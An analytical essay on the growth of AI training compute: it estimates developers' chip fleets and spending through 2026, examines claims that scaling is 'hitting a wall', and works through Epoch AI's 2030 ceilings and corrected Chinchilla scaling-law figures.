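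Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have the widest intervals, because each is one division of a company that uses AI chips for many other things. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI thinks about 3.4 million were installed and running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. DeepMind's share includes the part of that half that runs Gemini models for business customers, but excludes the part of the other half that Google uses for things like advertising. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall, but considers anything from a third to two-thirds plausible.

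The AI lab's share of Meta's chips is hard to estimate because Meta doesn't disclose how many its recommender systems use. These are the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that the lab has between 33% and 80% of Meta's working chips, but calls the range "vibe-sy". The estimate is based partly on an offhand remark on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommenders took 50–60% of Meta's GPUs.

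SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are at two sites in and around Memphis, and the company has disclosed how many it installed there.

Anthropic's figure comes from a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year, which is hard to reconcile with the memo's estimate unless Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year or cost much less. Amazon's Trainium chips, which make up perhaps half of Anthropic's fleet, are cheaper. Epoch AI also estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana gave Anthropic about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is plausible. The growth rate of 5.7 is less certain, because the 2024 figure is based on spending and the 2025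 figure on power.

### Spending in 2026

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The quarterly figure agrees with Anthropic's own accounts. Its compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). That implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts the first half at $8.95 billion, which leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

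Growth hasn't been steady. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was $2.5 billion in 2024, nearly six times the 2023 figure. Reports for 2025 range from $6.8 billion to $7.3 billion, the figure in Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026). Spending therefore rose less than threefold that year, before growth sped up again. OpenAI's cloud bill grew 2.4-fold in 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

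Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so capacity would normally grow faster than spending. In 2026, however, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% by May, according to Epoch AI. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that Anthropic has been paying more for scarce compute, and Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) suggests that a temporary discount from SpaceX ran out in the third quarter. Higher prices therefore probably explain some of the jump to nearly $10 billion.

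Some of Anthropic's new capacity also came from a competitor. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceXAI had been using. Deals like this can increase one developer's computing power very quickly without increasing the total across all developers.

Even so, the developers' chip fleets probably kept growing at roughly their earlier pace. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, which would roughly quadruple OpenAI's computing power again.

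### How developers divide their compute

Developers use their chips either to serve users or to do research, which here includes training. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down Anthropic's spending for the first half of 2026. The figures for OpenAI are more heavily rounded because they come from press reports.

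| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $2 billion | about three-quarters |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
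| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Anthropic's research figure for 2026 includes its own staff's use of Claude, so it is somewhat too high for research in the strict sense. The serving figure includes up to $640 million for people who use Claude for free. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending, down from as much as 44% a year earlier.

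Final training runs are a small part of research compute. In 2024, they took 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute, or about 7% of its total compute spending. Denain and Wu wanted to know whether OpenAI was unusual. They could compare it with MiniMax and Z.ai because both companies disclosed their research compute spending before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Both companies publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the FLOP that went into them. Denain and Wu turned FLOP into dollars with a version of the hardware formula:

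cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chips, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs $2.2 million. Neither the utilisation nor the price is public. Across the ranges assumed for pre-training (15–35% utilisation and $1.50–3.00 an hour), the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

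Subject to those uncertainties, final runs took about 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. A single video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's training total and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the training of video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but this estimate is low because the company's research compute spending still includes research on those models.

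Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy ideas that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally. The data do suggest that a low share for final runs isn't unique to OpenAI. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP.

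### Why a larger fleet need not mean a larger run

In 2025, OpenAI's computing fleet grew about 4.5-fold, but the share of spending that went to research fell from about three-quarters to a half. If OpenAI divided its chips in the same proportions as its spending, its research capacity grew only about threefold. Experiments also took a larger share of that capacity, and GPT-5 probably needed less training compute than GPT-4.5.

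The move to reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Denain and Wu assume that utilisation is around half as high in reinforcement learning as in pre-training, so a developer that shifts chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning can run them for just as long and still record far fewer FLOP.

Developers use the same chips to train models and serve customers. Anthropic describes its compute in its prospectus as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. Tom's Hardware reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar spent. At that rate, moving chips from customers to training means giving up a lot of revenue, at least while demand exceeds supply.

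Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Anthropic limited usage at peak hours and that OpenAI responded by promising to double its own limits. According to an unnamed source, Anthropic also schedules training around the peaks. Buying more chips would ease some of these constraints, but Anthropic has to order them long before it knows demand, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that buying too many could bankrupt the company.

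So far, serving customers doesn't seem to have crowded out research at Anthropic. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, yet the share of its compute spending that went to serving customers fell, and its research spending rose about fivefold. The prospectus figures don't show how much of that research spending went into the largest training run.

The fleets seem big enough to keep the trend in training compute going for now. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days performed 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was 17 times that size, so it could have performed about 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time. That is slightly more than the 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the fivefold trend implies for the largest run by December 2026. No developer would give nearly its whole fleet to one run for three months, but if OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in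 2026, a run of that size would need only about a fifth of it over 100 days.

This assumes that OpenAI could use the chips together, although they are spread over many sites. For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 GPUs. If those were GB200s, they had the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

If the computing power used for a training run grows fivefold a year while the developer's total grows fourfold, the run's share of the total grows by 25% a year and doubles about every three years. Developers could sustain this for some time if they were willing to use chips that would otherwise run experiments and serve users.

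### Is demand outrunning supply?

Developers may be less willing to put computing power into training if demand from users keeps growing. In May 2026 Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI used a model to estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce for users was growing by a factor of 3–4 a year. Demand for tokens appeared to be growing by a factor of about 10 a year. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presents this gap as a sign that a shortage was near or had already begun, and labels this as its authors' view, not Epoch AI's.

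If both rates were right, demand would outgrow supply by a factor of about three every year. The number of tokens people use can't outgrow supply for long, because chips have to produce every token. Use could keep growing at that rate for a time if developers had idle chips or moved some from training. After that, higher prices and usage limits would have to slow it.

The comparison is also difficult because a large model needs far more compute per token than a small one. If usage moves to smaller models, the same chips can meet much more demand. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* later estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million AI agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones.

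Newer figures make the gap look smaller. By Li's index, the world's inference capacity grew 4.6 times in a year. Digitec reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Four quarters at the slower rate would multiply revenue by 4.7. Demand may have grown faster than revenue, though, because revenue doesn't directly measure tokens and Anthropic was short of chips.

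## Who says the limits are near, who denies it, and do their figures hold up?

When people say that AI is about to "hit a wall", they may be making any of three claims:

- Compute cannot keep growing, because developers will run short of chips, power or money.
- More compute no longer helps much, so a larger training run produces a model that is hardly better.
- AI progress will stall, whatever the cause.

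Evidence for one kind of limit is often poor evidence for another. If compute stopped growing, better algorithms could still improve models. GPT-5, for example, probably beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Larger training runs could stop producing better models while developers still had plenty of chips. Steady progress in models doesn't show that compute can keep growing, because the progress may come from something else.

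### Suleyman's thousandfold forecast

Suleyman rejects all three claims in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, which he published on 8 April 2026. A shorter version, *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time*, appeared the same day in MIT Technology Review. He argues that training compute has grown a trillionfold since 2010 and will keep growing because chips, memory and networks are all still improving. He expects AI to keep improving as a result, because he thinks compute drives everything else. He forecasts another thousandfold increase in "effective compute" by the end of 2028.

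Suleyman's trillionfold figure runs from 10¹⁴ FLOP for early deep learning models in 2010 to just over 10²⁶ for the largest models of 2025, or growth of about 6.3 times a year. That rate is high largely because the starting point is so low. One of the two gaming GPUs that trained AlexNet in 2012 could do 10¹⁴ operations in about a minute at peak speed. AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so compute grew almost 5,000-fold in the first two years. From AlexNet to 10²⁶ FLOP, it grew about 200-million-fold, or roughly 4.5 times a year. Over a decade, growth at 6.3 times a year produces nearly 30 times as much compute as growth at 4.5.

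Starting with AlexNet is fairer because it excludes a one-off jump from small experiments to GPU runs lasting days. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, also starts there, fits a line through twelve models up to 2026, and finds that training compute grew only 3.5 times a year. Sharma warns that the slope depends heavily on which models are included. Using only the first and last of the twelve would give 4.8 times a year.

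Suleyman also overstates how far chips have outpaced Moore's law. Eight of Nvidia's V100 chips took 167 minutes to train BERT, an early language model, and eight GB200s take 3.4 minutes. He compares this nearly 50-fold speed-up with the fivefold improvement he says Moore's law would predict since 2020. But his essay dates the V100 to 2017 and the GB200 to 2024, and over seven years Moore's law predicts about an elevenfold improvement, which the newer chips still easily beat. He also cites a 16.5-fold speed-up in training BERT that came from using 32 times as many chips, 256 H100s instead of eight, rather than better ones.

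Suleyman doesn't show how he arrives at a thousandfold increase by the end of 2028. Two figures in the shorter version reproduce it, though: fivefold annual growth in training compute, and the eight-month halving of the compute needed for a given level of performance. The end of 2028 was 2.73 years away when he wrote, so

5^2.73 × 2^(2.73 × 12/8) ≈ 81 × 17 ≈ 1,400.

The forecast therefore assumes that both trends continue, so it can't be evidence that they will. It is also sensitive to the assumed growth rates. If physical compute only doubled each year, as it may have done since Grok 4, the same calculation would give an increase of about 110-fold.

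The thousandfold figure fits the trend only if "effective compute" includes algorithmic progress. Suleyman's own definition counts only the calculations that hardware performs, and by that definition the forecast would require growth of about 12.5 times a year, far above any rate he cites. Suleyman (2026) mixed the two meanings again on 22 April, when he wrote on X of "1000x the existing 1,000,000,000,000x". The trillionfold figure measures physical compute, and the comparable figure for the next increase is about 80-fold.

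Suleyman's eight-month halving is in line with two other estimates, but they corroborate it less than their agreement suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post of February 2026, lists the three together. Suleyman's figure comes from Epoch AI and concerns training compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms were improving about threefold a year, using the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The 2025 figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was about fourfold a year and was openly a guess.

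Suleyman's claim that leading labs are growing their capacity "nearly 4x annually" holds up well, since the five largest fleets grew about 4.2-fold in 2025. He also cites a forecast that the world's AI compute will reach 100 million H100-equivalents by 2027, a tenfold increase in three years, or only about 2.2-fold a year. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year while the world's supply roughly doubles, they must take a growing share of the total, which can't continue indefinitely.

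Suleyman's power forecast is the hardest to believe. He considers it plausible that by 2030 the world will add 200 GW of computing capacity every year. Sharma cites an International Energy Agency projection that all data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average draw of about 110 GW. Data centres draw roughly half their rated capacity on average, so this implies a total capacity of a little over 200 GW. Suleyman's figure would mean adding nearly that much in a single year, and he gives no calculation to support it.

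He says little about the limits themselves. He accepts that energy is a constraint but answers that solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper, which doesn't settle how quickly anyone can build and connect them. He mentions that sceptics raise a shortage of training data, then never returns to it. He sees no sign that the scaling laws are finished. But he also writes that the data centres now under construction "will settle the debate" over whether larger models will keep getting better, which seems right and means that the debate is still open.

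Suleyman has an obvious commercial interest. His employer, Microsoft, rents out AI computing power, and both versions of the essay promote its new Maia 200 chip. He calls it an inference chip, so it gives little support to claims about training.

### Can compute keep growing?

Hardly any AI executive says that compute is about to stop growing. Several say that it can't grow as fast as they would like.

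Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that shortages of components such as high-bandwidth memory, along with a retreat from open research, were limiting how fast AI could scale, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. A limit on speed is compatible with years of further growth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised a different problem at a Semafor event on 16 November 2026. Duprey's *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors Betting on Endless AI* (2026) reports his warning that many hardware suppliers were planning around the same few buyers. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* paraphrases him as saying that companies can deploy new data centres only so fast, although he expects the need for compute to keep rising in the long run. If he is right, chipmakers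 could have unsold chips while developers still wanted more compute, because too few data centres would be ready to house the chips.

The same article has a more bullish figure from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who announced in August that OpenAI had committed to 12 GW of computing infrastructure by 2030. Outside forecasters already expect OpenAI to have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, so if 12 GW were its total, capacity would only about double in the following four years. But the 12 GW may well be a minimum, or just the part that uses Nvidia's chips.

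Amodei's fear of bankruptcy from buying too many chips could also hold back growth, even if suppliers could deliver every chip a developer wanted.

The bluntest statement comes from academics. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence has a panel of experts assess the field every five years. The latest panel, 12 members chaired by the Oxford professor Michael Wooldridge, reported on 10 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that the panel found that scaling was running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models cost too much. The panel still expects progress, mainly from better algorithms and from smaller models that spend longer on each problem. Those models would still need compute, because a model that reasons for longer uses more of it per answer.

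### Does more compute still help?

The best-known exchange about a wall was mostly about returns to compute. In November 2024 several news reports said that OpenAI and other labs were seeing smaller improvements in their newest models than they had hoped. On 14 November Altman posted "there is no wall" on X. O'Toole (2024), in *AI Quotation of the Year*, reproduces the post with its timestamp and takes it to mean that AI systems will keep advancing. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall' in an apparent response* (2024) treats it as a reply to fears of a slowdown.

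Even on that reading, the post doesn't refute the reports, because AI could keep advancing while larger models brought smaller gains. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* notes that OpenAI had declined to comment on the reports, and that Altman seemed to deny their implications, if not their individual claims.

Other executives joined the argument within days. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, publicly asked whether scaling laws had hit a wall. *Nvidia's boss dismisses fears that AI has hit a wall* (2024), an article in The Economist, reports that Jensen Huang thought they had not. Nvidia earns more when developers believe larger runs are worth paying for, so his view is weak evidence without supporting data.

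Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who now runs the rival company Safe Superintelligence, was on the other side. Windows Central reported in late 2024 that he had admitted scaling seemed to have hit a ceiling. The Obsolete Newsletter points out that this got attention because he had been one of scaling's leading proponents. But Windows Central's summary is second-hand and doesn't specify whether he meant pre-training or every use of compute.

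Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that scaling was hitting a wall in a very narrow sense, because larger models were improving less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But in the same passage, which Willison (2024) quoted on 23 December 2024, he called the broader claim false, because developers had found that they could also scale the compute a model uses after training. Fortune (2025) reports that in January 2025 Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, similarly called the company's o1 model "a new scaling paradigm", while warning that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. CFG, a European think tank, reports Amodei's prediction that post-training could soon use more compute than pre-training.

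Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for longer than most that scaling has limits. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and in April 2024 that language models were reaching diminishing returns. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Marcus (2025) said his target was "pure scaling", meaning more data and more parameters, which he had said would eventually run out without fixing models' basic errors. He also pointed out that scaling laws are empirical generalisations with no physical law behind them. He's right, and that is a good reason for caution when extending them by several orders of magnitude, but it can't be used to predict when they will fail.

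Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks developers are building the wrong type of model. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* describes his view that advanced AI will need "world models" that learn from physical data as well as language. His objection fits best under diminishing returns, since he expects extra compute spent on language models to be wasted. It doesn't rule out large training runs, because world models might need them too.

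At Stanford in 2026, Altman replied to critics like LeCun. "Betting against LLMs scaling at this point feels quite misguided to me," he said, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He cited an OpenAI model that had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture, but conceded that language models still seemed much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement. The Decoder adds that Amodei had recently made similar remarks, but doesn't quote them.

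In another talk that year, Altman bet that researchers would find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. The transformer is the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM is an older kind of network. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as a retreat. I don't think the quotation supports that much, because a new architecture could make extra compute more useful.

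The transformer's history shows how, since developers have done most of their scaling with it. The remark is hard to reconcile, though, with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI already knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

Marcus also says that Hassabis no longer believes in pure scaling, and that Nadella and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, have "hinted at skepticism". He quotes none of them, so this is weak evidence of what Pichai thinks about any of the three claims.

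### Will progress stall?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told The Guardian that AI advances were more likely to continue than to stall, and called a stall "a minority scenario". He also saw "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", some unforeseen difficulty that researchers couldn't quickly solve, and said a financial crash could follow. Landymore reports this warning under a headline about a sudden wall.

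Predictions of a stall have done badly so far. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. It estimates that the acceleration began in April 2024, the same month Marcus argued that returns were diminishing.

The narrower claim about pre-training has held up better. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, but by only 6 points a year among models that don't reason. This fits Clark's account, but developers also moved much of their effort to reasoning models, which may partly explain the slower growth among the others.

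Forecasts of unbroken growth have a mixed record too. The 3.4-month doubling in training compute that Amodei and Hernandez measured in 2018 didn't last. Altman was right in November 2024 that AI would keep advancing, but GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Nearly everyone in this argument stands to gain from a particular answer. Infobae's *¿Podrá el auge de la IA generar suficientes ingresos para ser sostenible?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is seeking a stock-market valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and investors will pay that much only if they expect years of growth. OpenAI also plans to go public. Marcus has a newsletter, a book and a long public record to defend, LeCun promotes a rival approach, and Sutskever competes with the large labs. Bengio has less of a commercial stake, although his work on AI risk matters more if progress continues.

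Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve somewhat more weight. Altman's warning to chipmakers appears to be one, since a glut of chips would lower the prices OpenAI pays.

### Epoch AI's four ceilings

The most detailed attempt to calculate the limits is a 2024 study by Epoch AI, which asks only whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. For each of four constraints, Epoch estimated how much of the resource would exist by then, how much of it one developer could use for a single run, and how many FLOP that would allow. It assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that a developer could gather 10–40% of the available chips or distributed power.

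| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency also limits training. A model has to finish one batch of data before it starts the next, and each batch takes a minimum time because signals must pass through all the model's layers and between chips. Larger batches help only up to a point, so training a big enough model on all its data would take more than nine months, however many chips the developer used.

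The inputs are uncertain, and many are partly guesses, so the researchers gave each one a probability distribution based on its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. They also linked inputs that are likely to move together. For example, they assumed that heavy investment in chips tends to come with heavy investment in power.

Taking the constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the compute it estimates was used for GPT-4, about the same as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

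Epoch AI's power estimate, for example, scales up from Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

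To check whether 6 GW would be available, the researchers started with about 40 GW of US data-centre capacity and assumed growth of 15% a year, which gives about 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW. They assumed that the largest company would have a third of the 30 GW left for AI and could put 80% of its share into one run. That gives about 8 GW, only slightly more than the run needs.

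This margin is fragile because the 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers. If total capacity grew 10% a year, within the range Epoch AI considered achievable, it would reach only about 71 GW. AI would get 11 GW and the largest run about 3 GW, half of what it needs. At 20% growth, the run could have more than 15 GW. The 80% share is also far above current practice, since final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI reasons that a developer could use most of its newly built capacity for training before using it to serve customers.

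Data has the widest range because compute rises with the square of the number of tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, C ≈ 6ND becomes C ≈ 0.3D², so a 50-fold uncertainty in the number of tokens becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty in the size of the run. The estimate leaves out synthetic data, which Epoch AI thought might raise the ceiling a great deal.

Epoch AI's estimate leaves no room for growth faster than fourfold a year through 2030. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year from about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, the size that Epoch AI found feasible. If they instead grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they would reach that size in the spring of 2029.

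### What "technically feasible" leaves out

Epoch AI estimated what a developer could build, but explicitly did not assess whether one would choose to invest in it. It put the cost of the necessary cluster at hundreds of billions of dollars and suggested that investors might be persuaded by, for example, a model like GPT-5 earning more than $20 billion in its first year. Anthropic's revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 is similar evidence, though it covers all its models.

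The estimate also assumes that people act in time. New power stations could raise the ceiling, but only if a developer ordered them three to five years ahead, so most orders for a 2030 run have to be placed by 2027. Local opposition or regulation could delay a project that is technically feasible. The ceilings also don't measure how well a model would perform. A developer could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and find the model disappointing, although Epoch AI expected larger models to be much better.

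Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. Measured from Grok 4, that would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, two and a half times the 2024 estimate. The ranges are wide enough that the two figures don't contradict each other, but the newer one is a projection of the trend and shouldn't count as a second, independent estimate of the ceiling.

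According to the report, three things could credibly change the trend: a shift in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, or a change in how developers produce AI, such as automating much of their own research. The last of these could speed up growth. The report puts the cost of the hardware for the largest run at about $200 billion, and argues that this would be justified if AI could automate a significant part of the economy's work.

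By their figures, a frontier training run in 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it was under way. They expected that capacity to grow by a factor of 2.3 a year and training compute by a factor of four to five. At those rates, if runs didn't get any longer, a single run would need all the world's AI chips after about five to seven years. Longer runs would postpone that, but growth would have to slow well before then, because developers also need chips for research and for their customers.

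The paper is more cautious about capabilities. It predicts that scaling will keep improving performance on tasks where it has already begun to help, but says that scaling can't be used to predict when AI will match people at everything. It gave proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without help as an example of a task with little sign of progress. At Stanford the following year, Altman cited a result of roughly that kind, so the paper was too cautious in that case.

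The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The authors find that more compute in initial training still improves models, although a growing share of the gains comes from techniques that developers apply afterwards. They consider three outcomes plausible for AI progress by 2030: it could slow or plateau, perhaps because of bottlenecks in data or energy; continue at its recent pace; or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Their summary doesn't assign probabilities to these outcomes.

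## Does more training compute still produce better models?

Larger training runs have reliably lowered models' error at predicting text, although each tenfold increase in compute removes less error than the one before. The effect of this lower error on a model's abilities is much harder to predict. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning scale differently from pre-training.

### The scaling law

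The standard measure of prediction error is the loss. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. From their 400-odd training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

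L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
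| Corrected (2024) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, which matches the results of Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods and the ratio they used for Chinchilla. Hoffmann's team had averaged the fitting errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting software stop too early. One of the team's lead authors has confirmed this.

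To get the loss for a given amount of compute, take C = 6ND and choose the N and D that make the loss lowest. With the corrected constants, this gives

L ≈ 1.817 + 0.095 × (C / 10²⁵)^−0.178

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best size (parameters) | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 310 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.912 | 0.095 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.880 | 0.063 |
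| 10²⁷ | 3.3 trillion | 50 trillion | 1.859 | 0.042 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.032, the second by 0.021, and a third would lower it by 0.014. Each increase removes about a third of the loss remaining above E, so the gains keep shrinking but never suddenly stop.

With the original, uncorrected constants, each tenfold increase in compute would remove only 30% of the loss above the floor, but there would be more of that loss to remove. The floor, E, is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, about as large as the drop in loss from increasing compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

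The smoothness of the curve is weak evidence that gains from compute won't stop abruptly, because any formula of this shape is smooth. The formula also has to be extrapolated a long way. In the experiments where Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the compute in advance, the largest budget was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 10²⁷ is over 300,000 times that. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, says that scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, but cites cases where simple ones break down. Finally, the formula assumes that a developer can find 50 trillion tokens of text as good as the first trillion, which may not be possible.

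### Why loss doesn't translate simply into ability

The improvements in the table look tiny, but a small change in loss can make a large difference to what a model can do. The model gives the right next token a geometric-mean probability of 14.8% at 10²⁵ FLOP and 15.6% at 10²⁷ FLOP. A perfect model would reach 16.2%.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain this with a simple model. Suppose that an answer is T tokens long, that every token has to be right, and that errors are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then e^(−T × loss above E). Putting in the losses from the table gives these success rates:

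| Training compute (FLOP) | 1-token answer | 10-token answer | 50-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 91% | 39% | 0.9% |
| 10²⁶ | 94% | 53% | 4% |
| 10²⁷ | 96% | 66% | 12% |

The second tenfold increase in compute helps less than the first on one-token answers, but more on 50-token answers. Real errors aren't independent, and the tokens that matter in a hard problem are harder to predict than average, so these percentages aren't reliable forecasts. But they show how the same smooth fall in loss can look like diminishing returns on one test and a breakthrough on another.

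Researchers have argued for years about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes critics who attribute the suddenness partly to all-or-nothing marking, where a nearly correct answer to a maths question scores zero. It also records the reply that all-or-nothing performance is often what matters in practice, and that it is hard to pick in advance a smoother measure that would have predicted the jump. If that reply is right, a developer can forecast the loss of its next model fairly well without knowing what the model will be able to do.

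On a more pessimistic view, shrinking differences in loss mean shrinking differences in model quality. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two hypothetical developers, one whose spending on compute grows about 3.6-fold a year and one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The gap between their models' losses widens at first, peaks after a little over three years with the paper's constants, and then closes, because the bigger spender's added compute reduces loss by less and less.

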